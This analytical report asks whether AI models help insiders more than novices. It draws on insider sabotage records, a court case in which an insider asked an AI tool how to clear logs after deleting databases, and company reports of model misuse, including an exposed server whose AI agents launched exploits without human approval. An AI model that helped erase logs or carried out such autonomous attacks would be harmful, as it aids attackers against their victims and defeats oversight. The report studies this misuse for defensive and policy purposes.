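All these studies vary the model, and a few also compare people with more or less training. To test the claim about insiders, researchers would also have to randomly assign private knowledge of the target. Comparing real employees with outsiders wouldn't be enough, because employees also differ in skill, access and practice.

A two-by-two trial would test how private local knowledge affects the benefit people get from a model. Participants might try to restart a simulated boiler after a breakdown, a harmless task that needs the same mixture of general and local knowledge as many attacks. Everyone would get the published manual and the factory's old drawings. Half would also get a private file, invented for the trial so that no model could have seen it, with facts such as where the rerouted pipe goes and which gauge reads low. The others would get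 an equally long file of irrelevant material. Half of each group would have access to a model.

The earlier invented figures show what the results would look like if the complements argument were right. Suppose the model raises general skill from 0.30 to 0.90, and the file raises local knowledge from 0.02 to 0.90:

| | Without the model | With the model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
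| Without the private file | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| With the private file | 27% | 81% | 54 |

The difference between the two gains, which statisticians call the interaction, is 52.8 points. A positive interaction means that private knowledge makes a model more useful. The interaction would be negative if the model helped outsiders more, for instance because it discovered the same facts and so partly replaced the file.

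Researchers would have to choose in advance whether to compare ratios or percentage-point differences. In this table the model triples the chance of success in both rows, so an analysis of ratios would show no interaction, even though the gain is 54 points in one row and 1.2 in the other.

They would also need many participants. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting a difference of the same size between people with and without a model. With success rates around one half, a trial would need roughly 800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point interaction. A trial the size of RAND's could reliably detect only an interaction of about 45 points or more. That would be enough to detect the effect in the table, but the true effect would be much smaller if agents could find most of the local facts themselves.

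The task would also have to be hard enough to avoid a ceiling effect. RAND's challenges went from nearly impossible to easy in less than a year, so the designers would probably want several levels of difficulty.

A trial that recruited both novices and boiler engineers, and split each group four ways, would show whether specialists make better use of the file. The researchers should also record which local facts people without the file discovered, and how. A file can't provide an operator's trained ear or a badge that opens the boiler house, but this limit is useful here because it isolates the knowledge that someone could steal or sell.

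Researchers could run a version without human participants, testing an agent many times with the file and many times without it, and repeat the test whenever a new model came out. This would measure how much the private facts help the agent, but not how much a person who knows them could add. At the prices in RAND's retest, where a full set of challenges cost less than $20, even a few hundred runs would cost far less than the $1.9 million that METR gives for the Active Site trial.

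## What past insider cases show

Decades of records show what insiders did without a model, but no trial has tested how much a model helps someone who has inside knowledge of a target. A model would have added little if those insiders already had the skill they needed, but it could matter a great deal if many of them did only minor damage because they lacked technical skill. The records mostly suggest that insiders already had the skill they needed, though they can't include people who never tried.

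### Saboteurs who knew the system

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) is the most detailed study of insider sabotage, though it is now old. It examined 49 cases of computer sabotage at American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The researchers came from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. They counted former employees and contractors as insiders, and excluded cases where the main aim was to make money or steal information.

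Of the saboteurs, 86% held or had held technical jobs, most often as system administrators or programmers, and 90% had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases.

Insiders often didn't need much of their technical skill. In 61% of cases they used only simple methods, such as ordinary user commands. Some of these attacks were so damaging because the insider knew the particular workplace. One administrator at a defence manufacturer had built its network alone. He moved the software that ran production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a program he had planted deleted the last copy. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

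Another insider reported a security weakness that management never fixed, then exploited it after losing the job. A stranger with a good agent might have found the same weakness, but the insider already knew that it existed and that nobody had fixed it.

Insiders could also use what they knew after losing access. At the time of the attack, 59% of the saboteurs had left the organisation, and in 31% of all cases the employer had disabled the insider's access. Some insiders got back in with a colleague's password or an account they had created earlier.

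The typical case was far less serious than the one at the defence manufacturer. Losses were $20,000 or less at 42% of the organisations and more than $10 million at only 2%. Although the study was about critical infrastructure, 63% of the cases were in information and telecommunications, and none were in energy, water or chemicals. The study is therefore poor evidence about people who might sabotage machinery, though it is good evidence about angry computer staff.

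### How large is the insiders' share?

Insiders cause a fairly small share of recorded data breaches, and mostly by accident. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Insiders were involved in 12% of them. Employee errors, such as sending records to the wrong person, caused 1,750 breaches (about 8%), while deliberate misuse of access caused 766 (about 3%).

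Convenience was the motive in 60% of the breaches involving deliberate misuse. For example, an employee might email company files to a personal account so they can work from home. Misuse for money, spying or revenge therefore probably accounted for only 1% to 2% of all breaches.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 2005 study, because the two sources count almost entirely different events:

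| What happened | In the 2005 sabotage study? | In Verizon's 12%? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee deletes a database in revenge | Yes | Only if data also reached someone unauthorised |
| A fired employee does the same from home | Yes | No, because former employees count as outsiders |
| An employee takes a client list to a competitor | No, because the aim was theft | Yes |
| An employee emails files home to finish some work | No | Yes |
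| An employee sends records to the wrong person | No | Yes |

Verizon's figure is therefore very weak evidence of how common sabotage is. The company recorded another 375 incidents of misuse in which it couldn't confirm that any data had got out, and some of those may have been sabotage. Older figures suggest that sabotage is a substantial minority of insider computer crime. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) describe a collection of 150 cases, 54 of them sabotage.

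Theft and sabotage also seem to attract different people. Verizon knew the culprit's job in only 89 of the misuse breaches, but 54% of those involved ordinary users, whereas a large majority of the saboteurs were technical staff. This makes sense, because an employee who is already allowed to open the client list doesn't need technical skill to steal it. A model might help analyse the stolen files, but it wouldn't have been needed for the theft.

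Insider misuse fell from about 8% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to about 3% in the 2026 one. Meanwhile, the share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. This is only weak evidence that AI has not made insiders much more dangerous, because Verizon attributes part of the fall to changes in which organisations supply its data, and the insiders' share also falls when outsiders break in more often. The data also end in October 2025, before the strongest current models were released.

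### Where outsiders can't get in

Insiders are much more prominent at heavily guarded sites. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Bunn and Sagan found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. The remaining cases involved bulk material that nobody had noticed was missing, which they consider good reason to suspect insiders there too. They also attribute a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites to insiders.

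The complements argument predicts that contrast with ordinary data breaches. Almost anyone can try to break into a poorly protected office network from home, but few people can reach a store of nuclear material. When guards stop nearly all outsiders, the few thefts that happen will mostly involve insiders. Close to 100% of thefts can involve insiders even when thefts are very rare, so the high share doesn't mean that employees at nuclear sites are especially likely to steal.

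The totals also don't show that the thieves succeeded because of what they knew, since the thieves had access as well as knowledge. If access was what mattered, a model could teach an outsider everything they knew and the outsider still couldn't get in.

Sabotage at nuclear sites also shows that capability isn't the only limit on harm. In one case, somebody detonated explosives directly on a reactor's pressure vessel. Bunn and Sagan think many such acts, including this one, were meant to send management a message rather than spread radioactivity. These insiders could perhaps have done worse but apparently didn't want to. A model that made them more capable wouldn't necessarily have changed their aims.

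### Which cases reach the records

Two biases affect all these figures, and they work in opposite directions.

After an incident, insiders are easier to identify than outsiders. Only a limited number of people had a key or an account, and the organisation usually knows their names and addresses. In the 2005 study, system logs helped identify the culprit in 70% of cases. An intruder on another continent may never be identified, so insiders probably make up a larger share of solved cases than of all cases.

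Organisations often keep insider cases to themselves. Keeney and colleagues list several reasons, including too little damage to justify a prosecution, too little evidence and fear of bad publicity. Some cases go unnoticed because an employee who is stealing files can look much like one who is working. According to Verizon, reviewing what people with sensitive access did before they resigned has uncovered many breaches.

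A study of known culprits also leaves out everyone who got away. In 76% of the sabotage cases, the insider tried to hide their identity or actions, but investigators still identified them. If models prove good at helping insiders avoid detection, the insiders who benefited most will be missing from studies like this one. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so the percentages are rough at best. Individual cases can still show what an insider had and lacked.

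### The Maroochy Shire sewage spills

The best-known sabotage of industrial equipment by someone with inside knowledge happened in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in early 2000. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed the council's radio-controlled sewage system. He left in late 1999 and applied for a job with the council, which turned him down. Over the next few months he repeatedly sent false commands to the pumping stations by radio. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into local parks and waterways and onto the grounds of a hotel. Engineers searched for ordinary faults for some time before they concluded that a person was responsible. A court later sentenced Boden to two years in prison.

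Boden never worked for the council, and he no longer worked for the contractor when he attacked the council's system, so Verizon would class him as an outsider. But he knew the type of equipment and how this particular system was set up, and he had the hardware to communicate with it. His case is stronger evidence about the role of knowledge than the nuclear thefts because he had no authorised access at the time.

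A model could hardly have improved on what Boden already knew, but it might now give a stranger some of the same knowledge. A manufacturer's manual might contain part of it. The rest was specific to the council's system, though an agent might now discover some of that by exploring, as one did at Monterrey.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland who had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines. His job gave him legitimate access to the bacterium. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department concluded that he acted alone and closed the investigation in 2010.

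If the FBI was right, Ivins was an insider at the source of the material but an outsider to the people he attacked. All he needed to know about a newsroom or a senator's office was its postal address. He already had the material, a laboratory, and the long practical experience that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers scarce in biology, so a chatbot that explained microbiology would have added almost nothing.

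The case against Ivins is less certain than this suggests. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published a review of the FBI's scientific work. It concluded that the science alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from a flask in Ivins's charge but didn't prove it, and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. It didn't consider whether Ivins was guilty, which also depended on other evidence.

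The committee also found no scientific basis for saying exactly what skills the preparation required. This matters more here than the doubts about the flask, because people often cite the letters as proof that such an attack takes an expert insider. That argument relies on the FBI's choice of suspect, since the physical evidence doesn't establish how much expertise was necessary. We therefore can't infer from the case how far a less experienced person would have got, with or without a model.

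### The Akhter brothers

Court records from a recent American case show that an insider consulted an AI tool during an attack. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The company fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a criminal record. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

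According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he tried and failed to get in five minutes later. Muneeb was still connected. Starting at 4:56, he deleted about 96 databases over the next hour, including some that held investigative files and records of freedom of information requests.

Prosecutors allege that the brothers used an AI tool when they didn't know the database commands they needed. But the only two questions the indictment quotes, asked at 4:59 and 5:44, were about clearing logs. Muneeb had already deleted a Department of Homeland Security database when he asked the first. This suggests he could do the main damage without AI and used it to help cover up what he had done.

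The AI tool probably gave Muneeb little uplift, and the company's failure to revoke access for one of the two brothers mattered far more. Administrators clear logs for ordinary reasons, so Muneeb could probably have found similar instructions with a search engine in a few more minutes. Even with the tool's help, investigators reconstructed his actions almost to the minute.

Some of the other harm also depended mainly on access. About two weeks before the firing, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint through a government website that the brothers' employer maintained. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and somebody then used it to get into that person's email. Prosecutors say Muneeb also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and wrote scripts to try some of them on a hotel chain's website. They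 say he logged in to victims' email accounts hundreds of times. They don't allege that AI helped with any of this.

The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, records that Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib also signed a plea agreement but changed his mind partway through the same hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) explains why the judge later let prosecutors use the statement of facts Sohaib had signed. On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegally possessing firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The case page lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026.

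The U.S. Department of Justice mentioned the AI question when it announced the arrests, but said nothing about AI when it announced the verdict. The case clearly shows that an insider used AI during an attack, but it is poor evidence that AI made the attack possible or even much worse.

### Getting hired as a way in

North Korea has made insiders of its IT workers on a large scale by using stolen identities to get them remote jobs at foreign companies. The company posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, and a local accomplice keeps it running there so that the worker can operate it from abroad. Verizon estimates that these workers have used around 15,000 stolen identities, and that each worker typically uses three to five at a time. That would mean 3,000 to 5,000 workers, though Verizon stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. Companies don't have to disclose that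 they have hired one of these workers.

AI has apparently made it easier to get and keep these jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its Claude models to create professional backgrounds, pass technical interviews and do the work once hired. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Anthropic argued that the number of people the regime could train had previously limited the scheme, and that AI had removed this limit.

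That is Anthropic's interpretation of what it saw on its own service, without a comparison group of workers who didn't use AI. Some of the workers were also skilled. Several experts told Verizon that some companies had found that these workers were among their best new recruits. Skilled workers might have got the job without AI, and AI might mainly help them hold several jobs at once.

Even so, the scheme exposes a gap in the argument that insiders gain most. The argument depends on people either having or lacking access and private local knowledge before they use a model. But an employer gives both to anyone it hires by creating an account, sharing internal documents and assigning a colleague to explain how everything works. A model that gets someone through the interview therefore doesn't need any private facts about the company. In this case, the people who gain most from the model may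 be those who started with the least skill, and they gain by becoming insiders.

The scheme has only been shown to work under fairly narrow conditions. The workers have state backing, stolen identities and accomplices in the right country, which a lone novice wouldn't have. The job must also be remote, which rules out work such as operating an old factory boiler. Most of the known activity aimed to earn wages for the regime. Some in the industry suspect that the workers also give access to North Korean hackers, but Verizon couldn't find enough data to confirm it.

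Verizon also finds that the workers are moving beyond programming into human resources and marketing. If this continues, more of them will hold jobs that require little technical skill but may give them access to personal records.

### What a model would have added

Most of these insiders already had the general technical skill that a model is best at providing. The saboteurs in the 2005 study were mainly computer professionals, Boden knew the sewage equipment, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was an expert on the bacterium. As in the earlier invented example, a model would help experts like these much less than it would help insiders with limited general skill. On that reasoning, the people to worry about are employees with a grievance and good access but no technical training.

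The 2005 study includes a few people like this. A city government employee who was passed over for promotion to finance director deleted files from two computers the day before the successful candidate started. The police detective and city officials disagreed about whether all the files had been recovered, and the city let the employee resign. With a model's help, someone in that position might do more lasting damage.

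However, untrained employees may be rare in the records because they don't know how to commit sabotage. A model would then remove the obstacle, and sabotage by clerks and salespeople should become more common. Or they may be rare because their accounts don't let them do much harm, in which case a model would make less difference. The saboteurs in the study had technical skills, but nearly all had also received privileged access, and we can't tell from the figures which mattered more.

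The simple methods in 61% of cases favour the second explanation. If ordinary commands were enough for so many attacks, lack of skill can't have stopped most other employees. But a command that is simple for an administrator may not be simple for a clerk, who might not know that it exists or which server holds the only copy of something important. A model can explain the command, and an agent with access to the clerk's account might find the server, but the clerk may still lack permission to delete what is on it.

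Future records could help separate the two explanations. About 14% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had no technical job. If models are removing a real barrier for untrained insiders, that share should rise in newer cases, especially at organisations that haven't given ordinary employees more access. Investigators would need to record the insider's job, what their account allowed and what they asked the model. In the Akhter case, investigators recovered at least some of the questions, and the timestamps were more informative than the fact that Muneeb had used AI.

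## Who has been found misusing frontier models

Most insider records predate today's models. The companies that run the models have newer evidence, because people who misuse a model have to type their requests into it. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and often gives some information about the users. Those in the weapons and biology cases were specialists, while the hackers are harder to classify. Few people in any of the cases worked inside the organisation they targeted.

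The table sorts the main cases by what the users already knew and could reach. "Not reported" marks facts that Anthropic doesn't give.

| Case | Prior skill | Inside access | What the model supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile developers, Yemen | Expertise with their own hardware | None reported at a target | Guidance software | A test rocket apparently failed |
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Expertise with the hardware; probably linked to a defence manufacturer | None reported at a target | A specification, a long proposal and some software | Approval not reported |
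| Drone swarm, Russia | Expertise with their own hardware; a freelance team | None reported at a target | The core software | Tests in simulation and on circuit boards; combat use not reported |
| Electronic warfare, China | A defence researcher | None reported at a target | About 16 software modules | 12 versions of the software; military use not reported |
| Five biology cases | Working scientists | None reported at a target; some apparently had suitable laboratories | Anything from editing to a complete grant application | Research continued in at least one case; no weapon reported |
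| Lone hacktivist, Europe | Not reported | None reported | Coding, research on targets and coordination | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Student espionage group, China | Two computing undergraduates, one with industry experience; others not reported | None reported | Research on software flaws, attack tools and coordination | Targeted about 50 organisations and took data from at least two |
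| Recruiter of informants, China | Apparently intelligence work; no Arabic | None, but sought people who had it | Messages and live translation | Success not reported |
| Surveillance consultant, Mali | Not reported | Worked with the state intelligence service | Most of the engineering | The system went into use |
| Police and security offices, China | Police and security work | Yes, including a government surveillance database | Reports and profiles | One report named ten people for "control"; their fate not reported |
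| Security units, Iran | Surveillance work; technical skill not reported | Yes, their own case-management system | Software and data analysis | Singled out 39 opposition accounts; consequences not reported |

### Developers who already had the hardware

Anthropic says the users in the four weapons-software cases were working on equipment "with which they already had expertise and to which they had access". The complements argument would lead us to expect such users. The model did programming that they would otherwise have needed engineers for.

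The group in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, one to do research and one to check the code. When a test rocket appeared to fail, the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A novice could have asked for the same software, but would have had no rocket to test it on and so could not have learned from a failed test.

As at the Soviet anthrax plant, what the group knew that a novice didn't was mostly about its own project rather than a target.

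Claude may have saved these developers time more than it gave them new abilities. The Chinese anti-torpedo developer used Claude to write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and had it criticise each draft as a hostile expert would. Anthropic says this shortened the work but doesn't estimate how long it would have taken otherwise. A defence manufacturer can presumably find people to write and review a proposal. The Russian drone team, which also did ordinary civilian work, may have had fewer alternatives. It claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

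The category also selects for expertise. Someone with no hardware who asks a model about missiles might get a refusal and give up, and would hardly count as having a weapons programme. The four cases therefore show that specialists found the model useful, but not that they were more likely than novices to try to misuse it.

In two further cases, people doing office work related to weapons programmes used Claude to do more of their existing jobs. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to find suppliers and draft tender documents, which would otherwise have taken a clerk a long time. An editor of a Chinese defence publication, who led a team of three, used it to research a foreign weapon and its suppliers from public information.

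### Scientists whose intentions are unclear

The users in the five biology cases broke Anthropic's rules about where people may use Claude, but it is uncertain whether they were trying to cause harm. They were working scientists whose research could have served medicine as well as weapons, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm.

In one project, researchers planned to work on a mosquito-borne virus at a military institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). He called the situation "incredibly nuanced".

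The amount of help varied widely. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only older, weaker models. Anthropic judged the help, which covered data analysis, study ideas and design, "primarily clerical". In another case, the much stronger Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental plan.

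An agent working alone did well on Anthropic's virology planning test, so a person without scientific training might have got a similar application in the same hour. But the application described access to a high-containment laboratory, which a novice wouldn't have. Even if the model does most of the writing for everybody, only people with a laboratory and practical skill can use the result.

Anthropic concludes from these cases that state-linked researchers doing potentially dangerous work want American models and will go to some trouble to get them. It doesn't present the cases as evidence that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. Its conclusion is reasonable, but researchers may want a model without gaining much from it.

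### Hackers who don't fit the novice label

Of the people found misusing frontier models, the one most likely to be a novice is a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In spring 2026 the hacktivist targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The stolen data included about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which gave people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a website where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. Anthropic uses the case to argue that AI turns "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats.

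The account doesn't support that argument because it doesn't describe what the hacktivist could do beforehand. The hacktivist coordinated several agents, used purpose-built software and exploited a weakness that nobody had publicly documented. Claude helped to develop that attack, so the result could reflect the model's skill, the person's, or both. The case shows that one person can now do a great deal, but the description fits a good programmer working alone as well as it fits a beginner.

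Two members of the espionage group were undergraduates, but they are better described as junior specialists than as novices. They were studying computing and communications at a university in Hunan, China, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The Next Web attributes the operation to the two students, but Anthropic says only that they were among the operators, and it doesn't give the size of the group or the others' experience.

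The group used agents to look for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own test lab. The group also took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

If the students did much of it, that is a lot for people at the start of their careers. Several researchers in *Bio hazards* worried particularly about users with some expertise, and this group is a plausible example from hacking. Such people know what to ask for and how to test the answer, but they lack the years of practice that work on this scale would otherwise take. Agents can apparently make up for some of that.

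Experienced criminals gained as well. One Russian-speaking user had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. After finding an approach that worked on one AI company, the user tried it on about thirty others in roughly four days. The model let them make many more attempts, though Anthropic doesn't say that it taught them a new kind of crime.

The Monterrey intruder, some suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and some North Korean IT workers are better examples of people who lacked relevant knowledge, but they weren't necessarily novices at everything, since someone who knows little about water pumps may still know a lot about breaking into offices.

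### An outsider looking for informants

One case is relevant to the prediction that better models make insiders more valuable to recruit. A user working in Chinese tried to recruit informants with access to armed units in Syria made up of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. The user offered to pay for reports on the units. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

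The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote messages in the Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived and reviewed the messages for mistakes. The user apparently had the intelligence skills and the list of possible recruits, but needed help with the language, which a general model is very good at providing.

The outsider still needed somebody with inside knowledge, and the model made such a person easier to approach. It isn't known whether anyone agreed to report, and one attempt can't show that such recruitment has become more common. Intelligence services recruited people through interpreters long before language models existed. Still, this is a more direct example of the dangerous combination described in the complements argument than any of the hacking cases.

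### Insiders whose employers approved

The people in the table with the clearest inside access worked for governments and used that access against members of the public. No case involves an employee who used a model to attack their own employer.

An Iranian security unit gave Claude the source code of the government's own case-management system and had it build a new interface. This is an unusually clear example of private local knowledge, because presumably no outsider had the code. A Chinese municipal police unit likewise used Anthropic's coding agent to query a government surveillance database and prepare daily reports for supervisors. A stranger with the same model could have written a report in the same format, but couldn't have got the data.

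In Mali, a consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The consultant designed the system to bypass a legal requirement for a court order. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't affect the system, which runs on its own computers with a different model.

These officials and contractors had authorised access to the data but were not insiders among the people they were watching. They were also doing what their employers wanted, so an insider-threat programme, which looks for staff who betray the organisation, would have no grounds to stop them. Their cases show that a model becomes more useful when someone gives it privileged data, but they provide little evidence of how much it would help an angry employee who has to work in secret.

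Much of what the model added again seems to have been labour. According to The Next Web, Klein told Axios that governments were "effectively automating parts of the job" and that AI wasn't changing whom they targeted. A Chinese office that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Those analysts knew how to do the work without AI, but there weren't enough of them to do it on that scale.

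### Google's fully automated attack

The best-known recent case comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026. Google's researchers found an exposed server running AI agents that turned newly released security updates into attacks on websites that hadn't installed them, without needing a person to approve each attack.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as the first that AI had run from end to end. Google's own wording, which the article quotes, is narrower. It says attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a weakness and using it to break in. Somebody still had to build the system, connect it to several models and decide what it was for. A note in one of its files called it a "pilot", according to *Google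 finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

If attacks need no human involvement once the system is running, the operator's skill matters mainly while building it. Someone who downloads a finished copy might need very little skill. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google thinks the low barrier to entry makes further use of such systems highly likely, and that it warned they could help criminals with limited technical expertise. This is a prediction about future users. According to the accounts, the operators in this case wrote in Russian and were apparently interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The accounts don't describe the operators' skill, and Google didn't name a group or a state.

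It is also unclear how well the system worked. Matthews notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into with it. The server held data stolen from victims but also more conventional hacking tools, so the stolen data doesn't show what the agents achieved by themselves.

Many would-be attackers still seem unable to get a model to produce something that works. The makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. The ZionSiphon malware failed in a similar way. But nobody knows who made these attempts, and one working attack among hundreds is enough to do damage once people share it.

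Google's earlier reports from 2026 show what a model can contribute to an attack, but they also don't establish whether the attacker would have known how to do it without the model. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed somebody had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Google may have stopped the attack before its planned mass use. In September, Google described one criminal who planned, built and ran a campaign to steal login details in under six hours, on a scale that ITPro says is usually associated with larger groups.

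### What OpenAI and Microsoft add

Several of OpenAI's 2026 reports concern propaganda, where the relevant skills are writing, languages and organisation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that tried to influence American arguments about technology. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate fake research institute that seems to have reached few people. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI also banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. These look like organised groups with staff and a division of labour rather than beginners acting alone.

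OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian group that ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. If so, the operators could use whatever these employees knew about their own countries just by hiring them. The North Korean IT workers, by contrast, got access by being hired themselves.

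The Russian group used OpenAI's models mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see the group use the models to write the propaganda, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The group might have written it by hand or with another company's model, so OpenAI's records alone are a poor basis for judging what AI contributed to the operation.

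Anthropic describes Russian-speaking spies who stole data from hotel guests, among many other targets, and says that Microsoft had published its own report on the method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Because the two companies have different sources, their matching descriptions make it more likely that the thefts happened as Anthropic says, but they don't confirm how much Claude helped. Anthropic links the spies to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group, so they were probably already skilled.

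### Why the published cases aren't a sample

Companies publish only the cases that they have detected, investigated and judged interesting enough to report. The numbers of specialists and novices in these reports are therefore weak evidence that specialists are the main danger.

A company's choice of which cases to publish can by itself produce a large bias. Suppose that 1,000 novices and 50 specialists misuse a model, and that the company detects 20% of each group, or 200 novices and 10 specialists. If it publishes half of the specialist cases it detects but only 1% of the novice cases, because most of those are dull, its report will contain five specialists and two novices. Specialists would be about 5% of the people misusing the model but 71% of those in the report.

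More generally, if *S* and *N* are the numbers of specialists and novices who misuse a model, the ratio of specialists to novices in a report is

(*S*/*N*) × (*d*ₛ/*d*ₙ) × (*p*ₛ/*p*ₙ)

where *d* is each group's chance of detection and *p* is the chance that the company publishes a detected case. Readers see only the result. To recover *S*/*N*, they would need the other two ratios, which nobody has published.

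Detection could favour either group. Anthropic points out that users who openly state a malicious aim are often unsophisticated, and that skilled users can make dangerous work look legitimate. Some skilled users may not know what their work is for. Thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. These factors would make specialists harder to detect.

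The way companies search can have the opposite effect. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of that kind will mainly find people who work at research institutions and will miss novices with no affiliation. And since Anthropic built its biology classifiers largely to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, a novice may only get a refusal, which leaves little material for a case study.

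Companies also can't see what users do outside their platforms. The Yemeni missile group had built simulation software that didn't need Claude, and the Chinese electronic-warfare developer ran a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic learned of one Kenyan propaganda campaign only because OpenAI had passed on a tip. Google can see more than most companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 drew on investigations of break-ins and the group's own research, as well as on misuse of Gemini. But Google found November's automated system on a server that the attackers had left exposed, a mistake more careful attackers would have avoided.

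Even a complete list of misusers wouldn't show who gained most from AI, because the companies can't observe how each campaign would have gone without it. In most of the cases in the table, the misusers might otherwise have attacked more slowly, used a larger team or not attacked at all, and these alternatives imply very different amounts of uplift.

Companies could randomly sample the accounts they ban for serious misuse and, without naming anyone, record each user's apparent skill, any inside access, what the model supplied and what happened, allowing "unknown" as an answer. A hundred such accounts from each company would give a much better idea of who typically gets caught than a few dozen remarkable cases. The sample would still leave out everyone who avoided detection, and the users' skill would often be a guess.

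## Which attackers safety frameworks and laws have in mind

Developers have to decide which models need safeguards before they have a representative sample of misusers, so they have to make assumptions about who the attackers will be. They write many of these assumptions into their safety frameworks, which are companies' published plans for handling severe risks. A framework sets capability thresholds, such as being able to help a certain kind of person make a weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them.

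### Biology: people with basic training, then expert teams

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new kinds of weapon and a well-resourced team of attackers, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model reaches this threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

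OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar division. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without a person. These definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI decided in August the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

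Neither company's "novice" is a complete beginner. The English and philosophy students who took the written biology tests would probably fall below both definitions.

In March 2025 Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Its current weapons thresholds refer instead to well-resourced teams, whether or not a state backs them.

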